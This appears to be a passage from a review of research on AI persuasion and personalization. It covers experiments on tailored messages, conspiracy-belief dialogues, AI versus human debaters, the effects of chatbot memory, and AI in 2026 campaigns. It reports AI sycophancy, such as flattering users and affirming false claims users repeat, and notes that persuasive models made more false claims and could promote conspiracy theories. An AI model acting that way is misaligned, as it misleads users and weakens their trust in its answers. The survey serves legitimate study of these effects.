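Telling people about the tailoring seems to make little difference to their ratings. Matz and colleagues told some participants that an AI had written the ads for particular personalities, and Carrella and colleagues showed people pop-up warnings about tailored political ads. In both cases, people still rated the matched ads higher than the unmatched ones.

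### GPT-4 with and without the reader's details

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, measured attitude change and made the comparison fairer to the generic message. Their 8,587 American participants first answered questions about ten characteristics, including age, occupation, religion and party. GPT-4 then wrote an argument of about 200 words on one of four political issues. It received between one and nine real characteristics for some participants, false characteristics for others, and none for a third group. A control group read no argument.

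The instructions for the generic message also cast GPT-4 as an expert in political persuasion and told it to choose its arguments, tone and style to persuade as much as possible. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message added to agreement, compared with the control group:

| | Tailored to the reader | Generic | Tailored to a false profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
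| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 11.9 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 6.2 | 3.1 |

On average, the generic message did slightly better than the tailored one, although the difference could easily be due to chance (p = .23). The margin of error roughly rules out a tailoring advantage of more than 1 percentage point, but not a smaller one. On sanctions against China, the generic message did clearly better.

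More information about the reader didn't clearly help. Each extra characteristic added an estimated 0.13 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and no single characteristic was clearly more useful than the others. Readers were about 4 percentage points more likely to say that a tailored message would appeal most to someone somewhat similar to themselves. So GPT-4 had some success in writing for the right audience, but this didn't make that audience agree more.

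Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have relied on stereotypes. A message written for "a Democrat" might suit the average Democrat but put off the many who differ from that average. Another possibility is that the best argument for a policy is much the same for everyone. Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz warned against concluding that AI can't make messages more persuasive by personalizing them, and Hackenburg and Margetts agreed. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they write that they tested one model with one kind of prompt and expect other experiments to find an advantage.

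In two experiments reported in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle and colleagues (2025) also found no evidence that tailored messages did better than a single generic one. Most of the AI-written messages and conversations did move attitudes, typically by 2.5 to 4 percentage points.

### A comparison with human opponents

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) report a much larger figure in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 people debate a set topic online against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents had basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with a claim before and after the debate.

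People who debated GPT-4 when it had this information had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than people who debated a human who didn't have it. This means that when GPT-4 and a human opponent were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 did better 64.4% of the time (odds of 1.812 to 1).

In this comparison, GPT-4 replaces a human opponent and also has information that the human lacked. The effect of the information alone is the difference between GPT-4 with it and GPT-4 without it. GPT-4 without it did not do significantly better than human opponents, but this does not show that the information made the difference, because a significant result and a non-significant one may not differ significantly from each other. If GPT-4 without the information raised the odds by 20%, for example, the information would have multiplied them by 1.812 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.51, which is a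 rise of 51% rather than 81%.

Later papers have misreported the 81.2% figure. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) first describe the comparison with humans correctly, but then call it an 81.2% increase in the probability of persuasion with personalization, and use it to calculate how many participants they need. The second description leaves out the human opponents and confuses odds with probability. From a starting probability of 50%, an 81.2% increase in the odds gives a probability of 64.4%, while an 81.2% increase in the probability gives 90.6%. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) cite the debates among studies in which people rated tailored AI messages as more persuasive than generic ones, but the 81.2% figure is not based on ratings or on a comparison with generic messages.

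Dalmiere and colleagues' own experiment is a reason to be cautious about GPT-4's success in debates. They gave 835 Americans texts on ten issues that had produced a lot of attitude change in Salvi and colleagues' work. GPT-4 tailored its texts to each reader's profile, but they changed attitudes no more than a neutral text did. All the AI-written texts were tailored, so the experiment can't show whether generic ones would have worked better.

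### Three ways of personalizing a conversation

The largest test by far is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which the journal *Science* published in December 2025. It involved 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The researchers compared models that had information about the user with models that did not, and supplied the information in three ways:

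- They added the person's initial score on the issue, and the person's own written explanation of it, to the model's prompt.
- They trained models on earlier persuasive conversations together with people's scores, explanations and nine demographic and political details.
- They used the same information to train a "reward model", a second model that predicts how far each possible reply will change someone's mind. It then picked the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn.

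Overall, personalization added 0.43 percentage points to attitude change (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). None of the three methods added more than 1 point in any of the studies. The gain is probably real, since the interval excludes zero, but it is less than a twentieth of the average effect of a conversation, which was 9.4 points.

Prompts that required no personal data increased persuasion more than personalization did. The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight prompts. Conversations moved people 8.3 pp with the basic prompt, "Be as persuasive as you can", and 10.6 pp with one that emphasised facts and evidence. That difference is about five times the gain from personalization. The moral reframing prompt, which also fits an argument to the listener's values, did significantly worse than the basic one.

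Training unrelated to the individual user also had a larger effect than tailoring the message. A reward model added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of two open models. The effects of two similarly sized versions of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained differently, were 3.5 points apart. The researchers estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add 1.6 points.

The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them give more information. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more attitude change. But the most persuasive models also made more errors when prompted to be informative. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with the information prompt, compared with 78% with other prompts. The false claims may be a side effect rather than the reason the models were persuasive, because telling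 one model to use made-up information did not make it more persuasive.

These results may understate how useful it is to know about a person, because even the models without a profile could learn about the person from the conversation. Someone who opposes higher taxes because he can barely pay his bills will probably say so. The 0.43 points therefore measure what a profile adds to a conversation, and a profile might add more to a message that the reader can't reply to.

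*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes experiments on AI and political persuasion that Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. In three of them, chatbots tailored their answers to the political preferences that participants had given. When Lin and colleagues later analysed which strategies had worked, personalization appeared to be the most effective. They then ran a fourth experiment in which one group got answers without personalization, and found no significant difference.

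The fourth experiment is better evidence because it compares people who received personalized answers with people who didn't. In the earlier experiments, a chatbot might have tailored its answers more when people revealed more about themselves, and those people might have been easier to persuade anyway. Personalization would then look effective even if it made no difference.

### Donations, abusive comments and a flood barrier

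Caffier and colleagues measured donations of real money. Each participant saw six short social media posts, each for a different cancer charity, and could divide a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the rest. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and others were tailored to a different kind of person. For example, an older, religious, right-wing man might see a post meant for a young, left-wing woman who was not religious.

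In the first study (658 participants), tailored posts did not raise significantly more in donations than generic ones, and wrongly tailored posts raised the least. In the second (642 participants), tailored posts received an average of 13.7% of the bonus, almost a quarter more than generic posts (11.1%) or wrongly tailored ones (11.0%). Both studies used the same GPT-4.5 posts, so better AI writing can't explain why tailoring helped only in the second.

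The gain of almost 25% was worth about a quarter of a cent per post. Participants were dividing one small sum between charities with similar aims, so tailored posts may have shifted money from one charity to another without making people more generous overall.

*Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026) studied counterspeech, which is a reply that challenges an abusive comment or tries to calm the discussion. Versions of an older Llama model answered 128 toxic comments from political forums on Reddit. One version received the preceding messages and ten of the commenter's earlier comments, while another received only the toxic comment. When raters saw only the toxic comment and the reply, they thought the first version was more likely to persuade the commenter to be civil.

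Several other versions that used the author's history or the conversation got worse ratings, but tailoring was probably not the reason. The researchers had also trained those versions on other online conversations, after which their replies often contained no attempt at moderation. One of them was given the same information as the successful version, yet 91% of its replies contained no request or appeal for better behaviour.

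The roughly 4,800 raters guessed how a reply would affect someone else, so their answers are weak evidence of persuasion. Cima and colleagues also describe a field experiment by Bär and colleagues that observed what people did after receiving a reply. In that experiment, replies written to fit the hateful post could increase toxicity, while generic warnings reduced later hateful posts.

Yazan and colleagues chose a topic on which nobody could have a prior belief. Their 407 British participants read about a flood barrier for an invented city, and about experts who wanted to set aside money for the project's risks. A chatbot running GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts were exaggerating, using the same counterarguments for everyone. For some participants, it explained its points with analogies from their work, studies or hobbies. For some, it was also warm, with praise and emojis.

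The plain chatbot reduced people's confidence in the experts most. Adding either personal analogies or warmth alone made it about 7 points less effective on a scale from 0 to 100, but a chatbot with both did about as well as the plain one. These changes did not clearly affect what people decided. Depending on the version, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation.

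### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers compare a tailored message with. In Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment, messages tailored to the reader's real characteristics were 55% more effective than messages tailored to false ones, but 22% less effective than generic messages. Neither difference was statistically significant, but they show how the same messages can appear to succeed or fail depending on the comparison. Researchers who compare matched ads only with mismatched ones will tend to find that tailoring works, partly because a mismatched message can do harm, as Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues argued.

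The strength of the generic message also matters, because tailoring has less to add when a model can already write a strong argument for everyone. ChatGPT wrote its generic message about a weekend in Rome without being asked to consider what makes the trip attractive, whereas GPT-4 was told to make its generic political arguments as persuasive as it could.

*LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), by Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, compared personality-tailored ads written by AI with ones written by human experts. People preferred the AI's ads 51.1% of the time, which is practically a tie. In a second study, the ads used general principles of persuasion, such as appeals to authority, and people preferred the AI's ads 59.1% of the time. An AI evidently doesn't need a profile to do better than human writers, but the two studies differ in other ways, so they don't show that tailoring hurts.

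Results can also depend on whether a study measures ratings of persuasiveness or attitude change. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 British people discuss a topic with an OpenAI model that took a random side and behaved like either an introvert or an extravert. People rated the model as more persuasive when it shared their opinion, but they moved further towards its position when it disagreed with them. Whether its personality matched theirs affected neither result.

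Eder and colleagues had no control group, so some of that movement may just be people giving milder answers the second time. Even so, a company that chose the highest-rated chatbot might end up with one that mostly agrees with its users.

Ratings don't always overstate the benefit of tailoring, so their use can't explain every positive result. In Caffier and colleagues' second study, people rated GPT-4.5's tailored and generic posts almost equally persuasive (4.93 and 4.94 out of 7), although tailored posts in general raised more money.

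Most experiments are too small to detect a gain of 0.43 points, which is why other results seem to conflict. If people's final answers still vary by 15 points after researchers adjust for their earlier answers, an experiment would need about 19,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain. Hackenburg and Margetts, Argyle and colleagues, and Lin and colleagues (in their fourth experiment) found no benefit, but their results are compatible with a small one.

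Better information about the reader might produce a larger gain from tailoring. According to Yazan and colleagues, Teeny and Matz argue that tailoring to demographics shouldn't help when people don't care much about those characteristics, and that personality or moral values would work better. A person's own reasons for a belief seem more useful than either, because they show which objections the message has to answer. Yet in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the information used for tailoring included people's own reasons, and the gain stayed below 1 point. One of the study's methods had also learned from tens of thousands of earlier conversations, so a lack of data about what works can't fully explain the small gain either.

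A model must also use the information well. When Matz and colleagues gave an older version of ChatGPT several traits at once, it wrote a sentence for each trait instead of a message for a person who had all of them. Newer models may combine traits better, but the chatbot with the flood barrier ran on a much newer model and its tailoring still didn't help. It began its explanations by mentioning the person's background, and its answers were about 21 words longer but gave no further reason to doubt the experts.

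The topic probably matters for a similar reason. An ad for Rome can describe museums to one person and nightclubs to another, so each learns about something they would enjoy. An ad for sneakers has less to vary, which might be why tailoring made no clear difference there. On a political issue, the facts that support a policy are the same for everyone, and a model with no profile can present all the best ones. A profile should help most when people want different things from the same product or policy and the model wouldn't otherwise have mentioned what this person wants.

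## Adaptation through conversation and memory

A chatbot without a profile of a person can still adapt to them by answering their objections or drawing on earlier conversations. Experiments that test profiles don't measure how much this helps. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that conversations persuaded people more than static messages did, but conversations usually also give people more to read, so the result doesn't show that adapting to them helped.

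### Answering a believer's own reasons

Two people can believe the same conspiracy theory for different reasons. One may think the moon landing was fake because the flag seemed to wave, and another because the photographs show no stars. An article about the flag is unlikely to persuade the second person. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that earlier attempts to debunk conspiracy theories had failed partly because they didn't address each believer's own evidence.

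Researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, condensed each description into one statement, and the participant rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then gave the model the person's reasons and rating and told it to argue against the theory over three rounds of messages, which took about eight minutes. A control group talked to the model about an unrelated topic.

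Among people who discussed their theory, belief in it fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the first experiment, 27% of them ended below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The effect had not clearly shrunk ten days or two months later. Belief fell less, by about 6 points, among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world.

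These figures come from the original *Science* article, which contained errors. In 2026, the journal published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which explained that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. Costello and colleagues released corrected data that September. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people instead of 2,190, and the average reduction in belief is still about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

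So the effect is probably real. But the control group discussed an unrelated topic, which means the experiments can't show whether the conversations worked because they were tailored or because they contained a lot of good evidence.

### Which ingredient did the work

To find out, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, removed possible causes one at a time. In their first experiment, 1,290 people went through much the same procedure as before, with these results:

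| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9 |
| People knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The conversation was framed as a debate | 11.9 |
| The AI had to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI had to be as brief as possible | 13.8 |
| The AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Banning evidence and reasoning was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. The model then used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling instead. The other changes may have had effects too small to detect reliably, since the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points.

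The second experiment tested whether the conversation itself mattered. Some people had the full conversation, this time with GPT-5.2, and others got a single message that answered the reasons they had given. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the conversation, 11.8 after the single message and 1.4 in a control group. After adjusting for people's earlier beliefs, the researchers estimated that the single message had 79% of the conversation's effect (95% credible interval 58% to 101%). Responding to what people say during the conversation therefore seems to add a little at most.

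The single message was tailored too, so this doesn't mean that tailoring adds little. In both experiments, every version meant to change the participant's belief had the model respond to a theory the participant had described. A direct test would compare those messages with the best argument the same model could address to everyone who believes that theory.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to such a test. The researchers studied people who believed conspiracy theories about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 or the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, within days of each event. Some participants discussed their theory with a model that tried to talk them out of it, some read a fixed list of the known facts, and some chatted about an unrelated topic.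 The conversation reduced participants' belief in their theory by 5.6 points more than the list did in the Trump experiment, and by 6.5 points more in the Kirk experiment. The list reduced belief barely more than the unrelated chat did.

The tailored conversation did better than the untailored list of facts, but it also differed from the list in making arguments. The model often relied on advice that would suit any believer, such as not jumping to conclusions before there is enough evidence, because so little was known about Trump's attacker. A generic essay making the same points might have done nearly as well.

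The basis for the tailoring may not matter much either. In *Dialogues on Democracy* (2026), Hopkins, Costello and colleagues had a model discuss claims of election fraud with Republicans who believed them. One version tailored the information it gave, and another appealed to the person's values. Both reduced belief in the claims, with no significant difference between them. However, both versions also answered the person's specific claim.

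The effect varied little with the audience. In the three experiments pooled for *Just the Facts*, people with more trust in AI changed their beliefs more, by about 2 additional points for each step on a seven-point trust scale, but those with low trust still moved by more than 10 points. The effect did not clearly depend on whether people had heard counterarguments before or had friends and family who shared the belief. Women moved 8 points further than men in one experiment, but three similar experiments showed no such difference, so the gap was probably due to chance.

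The method also works for false claims. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a model argued for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. Both kinds of conversation changed average belief substantially. People rated the model as more informative and collaborative when it argued for the theory, so high ratings did not show that they had learned something true. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories.

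### AI against trained persuaders

People can also listen to an objection and answer it, so comparing AI with skilled human persuaders helps show whether AI is unusually good at this. Earlier evidence suggested that it isn't. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference between AI and human persuaders (0.02 standard deviations). However, the results varied a lot between studies, and more than half of the estimates came from static messages. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the newest model tested was Claude 3.7.

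Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then tested newer models against much stronger opponents. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy and then chatted by text with a partner who tried to persuade them. The partner was either a person or one of several AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and nobody told the participants which. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table shows how many percentage points each group of human persuaders added to agreement and how much further AI moved people:

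| Human persuaders | Attitude change | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the ten policy issues themselves, had about eight paid hours to research them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. No individual human persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above AI's average.

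For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made about 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, which could easily be chance, and the AI was still 4.1 points ahead.

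The AI's lead over coached debaters disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write shorter messages and reply more slowly. Normally, it wrote 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. The restricted version wrote 55 words, took 92 seconds, and did about as well as the debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

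AI's persuasive advantage seems to come mostly from how much it can write in the time available. When restricted to short messages, AI was only as persuasive as the debaters, even though it could still read every reply and held conversations of normal length. If it were much better than people at working out what each listener needed to hear, it should have kept some of its lead. This evidence isn't conclusive, because short messages also leave less room to use whatever the AI learned about the listener.

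Approaches that depend on getting to know the listener didn't help the human persuaders either. They reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied on facts.

### Whose minds AI changed more than people did

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether 14 audience characteristics changed the size of AI's lead, and two did. AI was ahead by 8.7 points among people who started out less favourable to the policy and by 3.7 points among those who started out more favourable. It was ahead by 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew more.

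These figures measure the gap between AI and human persuaders, not how easy people are to persuade. Suppose AI moves one group by 10 points and humans move it by 2, while AI moves a second group by 15 points and humans move it by 11. AI's lead is larger in the first group (8 points against 4), but both AI and humans persuade the second group more. So the results don't show that uninformed people are especially easy for AI to persuade. The difference by prior belief may also arise partly because people who already agree have less room to move on the scale.

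AI was clearly more persuasive than the human persuaders in 45 of the 49 subgroups the researchers examined, so there is no sign that some kinds of people respond better to a human. A campaign choosing between these persuaders for a text conversation could have used AI for everyone.

### Tailoring by volume

The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the restricted version made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in average attitude change. The number of accurate claims explained less of it (75%), which suggests that false claims persuaded people too.

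People's ratings of the conversation fit this pattern. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI, people rated the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned about 12 points lower out of 100, and how well it understood them about 7 points lower.

None of this proves that the claims themselves did the persuading. The restriction changed the length, speed and content of the messages all at once, and a correlation across 13 averages can have many causes. *Just the Facts* also seems to point the other way, because a brief version of the AI, which wrote half as many words, was no less effective. But that version still made 17.7 claims per conversation, compared with 26.2 normally, a much smaller cut than from 37 to 12. If persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, and the loss of 4.2 points in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment is a guide to how steeply,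 the expected loss in *Just the Facts* is:

4.2 × log(26.2 ÷ 17.7) ÷ log(37 ÷ 12) ≈ 1.5 points

The experiment was far too small to detect a loss of 1.5 points, so the two results are compatible.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why more claims might persuade people more. Each claim could add a small persuasive effect. People could take a long list of claims as a sign of a strong case without weighing each one. Or more claims could make it more likely that at least one is an argument the listener is receptive to.

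With the last idea, an AI would in effect tailor its case by making many claims, so that at least one is likely to suit the listener. Suppose Tom is receptive to one in ten of the claims an AI could make for higher taxes. If the AI picks n claims at random, the chance that at least one suits him is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 72% with 12 claims and 98% with 37. A profile of Tom that doubled the AI's success rate, to one claim in five, would raise the chance from 72% to 93% with 12 claims, but only from 98% to nearly 100% with 37.

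This would explain why profiles add so little to conversations with AI. But if suitable arguments were much rarer than one in ten, a profile would still help a chatbot that makes 37 claims.

Nobody has tested the idea, and Hackenburg and colleagues say that their data can't distinguish between the three explanations. An experiment could hold the number of claims fixed and give some people claims chosen for them and others claims chosen for somebody else. Well-chosen claims should persuade more if volume works by including the right argument for each person, but the choice shouldn't matter much if people are merely impressed by a long list. One reason to doubt the idea is that profiles didn't help GPT-4 choose arguments in Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment, even though its messages were too short to include every argument. Those profiles may have contained the wrong information, though.

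### How long the effects last

In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed their participants again. Among the 2,782 who gave their views on the policies, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

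Most of the effect therefore disappeared, although what remained is still larger than the immediate effect of the presidential ads on people's opinions of the candidates. In the conspiracy experiments, by contrast, the effect had hardly changed after two months. The difference may be due to the longer delay here. It may also be that people keep hearing arguments about taxes or immigration from both sides, while someone who gives up a theory about the moon landing may not think about it again for months. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which also dealt with British political issues, more than half of the effect had gone after one month.

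The same pattern appeared in a fourth experiment, which measured donations. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with Claude Opus 4.6 or with canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. Compared with a control group, Claude raised donations by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither type of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

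These results come from paid participants in single conversations with strangers. Many people talk to a chatbot every week, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

### What a chatbot remembers

A chatbot can also adapt to what it learned in a user's earlier conversations. ChatGPT's memory system draws on past conversations for new answers, even if the user never asked it to remember anything. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), researchers at Princeton tested whether this affects political answers just before the US midterm elections of November 2026.

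The researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension used each person's account to send ChatGPT questions such as who to vote for if you care most about the cost of living. It sent each question twice with memory on and twice with memory off. Two AI models from different companies rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without being told whether memory was on.

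ChatGPT's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so the researchers asked twice without memory to measure that variation. They found that answers with and without memory differed from each other by 0.12 standard deviations more than the two answers without memory did, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party. If the scores follow a bell curve, an answer with memory would lean further towards the user's party than one without it about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if memory made no difference.

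Some shifts were larger than the average. With memory on, the answer one Michigan Democrat received about the Senate race moved from neutral to −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. But only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote made such recommendations. The slant came mostly from which points the answers emphasized.

ChatGPT's memory moves its answers slightly towards Republicans, which might surprise those who suspect it of bias against them. The results are preliminary, and the researchers warn that their numbers may change. The comparison is good because each user serves as their own control and any constant bias in the AI judges cancels out. But it measures only the answers, so it can't show whether memory changed anyone's opinion or vote.

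### Agreeing with the user

Answers that lean towards the user's side may be sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them even when they are wrong. Training on human ratings is probably part of the cause. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported in 2024 that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched their views, and that both people and the models trained to imitate their preferences sometimes chose a sycophantic answer over a correct one.

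Users can also push a model into agreement. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test of seven models in which a user repeated the same false statement throughout a conversation. The models affirmed it in 0.08% to 12.3% of their responses, and some switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting it. This adaptation is the opposite of AI persuasion, because the chatbot's answer changes while the user's view stays the same.

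A chatbot could still argue against someone in a sycophantic manner. *I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) compared three older models' replies to opinions posted on ChangeMyView with human comments that had changed the poster's mind. Nearly all the AI replies expressed trust in the poster, often by opening with a phrase like the one in the title, and they tended to mirror the tone and intent of the original post. In 83% of comparisons, paid raters thought the AI reply was more likely to change the poster's view.

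The posters never saw those replies, so the raters were only guessing at how somebody else would react. Two findings also suggest that the friendly manner isn't what persuades people. Expressions of trust were among the least common features of the successful human comments. In *Just the Facts*, the version of the AI that had to inform rather than persuade did much less to build rapport, yet reduced belief just as much. A sycophantic manner may improve a chatbot's ratings more than its ability to change attitudes.

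### Signals people don't know they are sending

People also reveal information without saying it. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave a chatbot 24 people's heart rates and pupil sizes, measured by sensors in a virtual reality headset. Each person had four spoken conversations in which GPT-4 Turbo argued against one of their opinions. In two of them, the model received these signals and was instructed to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without saying so. Participants learned about the sensing only after the second conversation.

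Before they knew, people rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the signals. Over all four conversations, their opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position when it had the signals, also on a seven-point scale. That is about 10 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1 to 18.

This would be a very large gain from personalization if it came from responding to people's physiological signals. But the chatbot without the signals also lacked the instructions to infer the person's state and adapt to it. The two versions also argued differently, with question marks in 68% of the replies with sensing and 92% of those without. A chatbot that asks fewer questions and makes more assertions might be more persuasive even without physiological data. To separate these explanations, the researchers could have given the model the same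 instructions but another person's signals, much as Hackenburg and Margetts gave GPT-4 false profiles.

After participants learned about the sensing, they rated the chatbot as less persuasive, and the ratings advantage from having the signals shrank to 0.33 points. They always learned about it halfway through, so the ratings may have fallen because they were getting tired of arguing. How far their opinions moved did not clearly change, but 24 participants are too few to rule out that knowing about the sensing made opinions move less.

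## The argument that tailored AI persuasion is dangerous, premise by premise

A chatbot that remembers a person's opinions or senses their heart rate sounds like a dangerous persuader. The argument that tailored AI persuasion is dangerous has six premises:

1. People respond differently to the same argument.
2. A persuader can infer those differences from data.
3. A message tailored to them persuades better than the best generic message.
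4. AI makes tailoring cheap.
5. Many people will be exposed to tailored messages.
6. The resulting influence is harmful.

The first premise is true of how people rate arguments, but less true of how much arguments change their views. The second is partly true, since programs can infer people's traits and reactions better than chance but are often wrong about individuals. The third is probably true, but the effect is small. Personalization added 0.43 percentage points in the largest test.

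Such a small advantage could still matter if tailoring were nearly free and reached most people in a country, so the argument depends heavily on the other three premises.

### What AI makes cheaper

The premise about cost is clearly true of writing. A campaign that wanted to send every voter a different letter once needed somebody to write each one. A language model can write each letter in seconds, and adding a few facts about the reader to its instructions costs almost nothing.

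Campaigns have to pay to reach voters as well as to write the messages. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, with this expense included, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. With $1 million, a campaign could persuade 10,000 voters by traditional methods, or between about 13,000 and 21,000 with AI. The extra voters could decide a close race, but the saving is much smaller than the fall in the cost of writing would suggest.

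### How campaigns used AI in the 2026 midterms

The most visible use of AI in the US midterm elections of November 2026 was in advertising. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 elections (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Groups affiliated with the Republicans produced 90% of the ads. The total had grown quickly. *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) had counted 164 ads by early September.

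An AI-generated ad isn't necessarily tailored, though. A campaign can use AI to make a video and show it to every voter in the state, so these sums don't measure how much tailoring went on.

Campaign text messages came closer to what the argument describes. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that a person usually writes the first text, and a chatbot trained to sound like the candidate takes over when somebody replies. The chatbot answers questions about topics such as taxes or police reform. It also records what the voter wants, which the campaign can use in later messages.

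Vector Political, a firm that runs such chatbots, told NPR that it had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. It said that 5% to 10% of people replied, and 10% to 20% of those exchanged ten or more texts. So 0.5% to 2% of the people it contacted had a long conversation. The company sells this service, so it has little reason to understate these figures.

Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS News he was "personally pretty against AI", but he used chatbots to text voters because they could help people feel listened to (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*).

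Campaigns also tried to influence the chatbots that voters were already using. *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, describes a consulting firm's plan for Mike Minogue, the Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts. The firm proposed creating hundreds of policy pages that chatbots could easily read, and paying for placements on websites that chatbots often cite. It would then check the chatbots' answers about Minogue and revise the pages until those answers reflected his platform.

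The campaign doesn't need to know anything about individual voters to use this method. Everyone's chatbot draws on the same pages, and any tailoring happens when it answers, as in the Princeton audit of ChatGPT's memory. The method may reach many more people than texting, because about 25% of eligible voters have asked a chatbot about a candidate when deciding how to vote, according to the head of the National Conference on Citizenship, quoted by Reuters.

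### Why laboratory effects have not appeared at scale

AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if this ability carried over to real politics, its effects should be visible by now, and that they aren't. Republicans did most of the spending on AI ads and lost badly. If their ads had changed many minds late in the campaign, they should have beaten their polls, but polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters got replies from only 1.7% of them.

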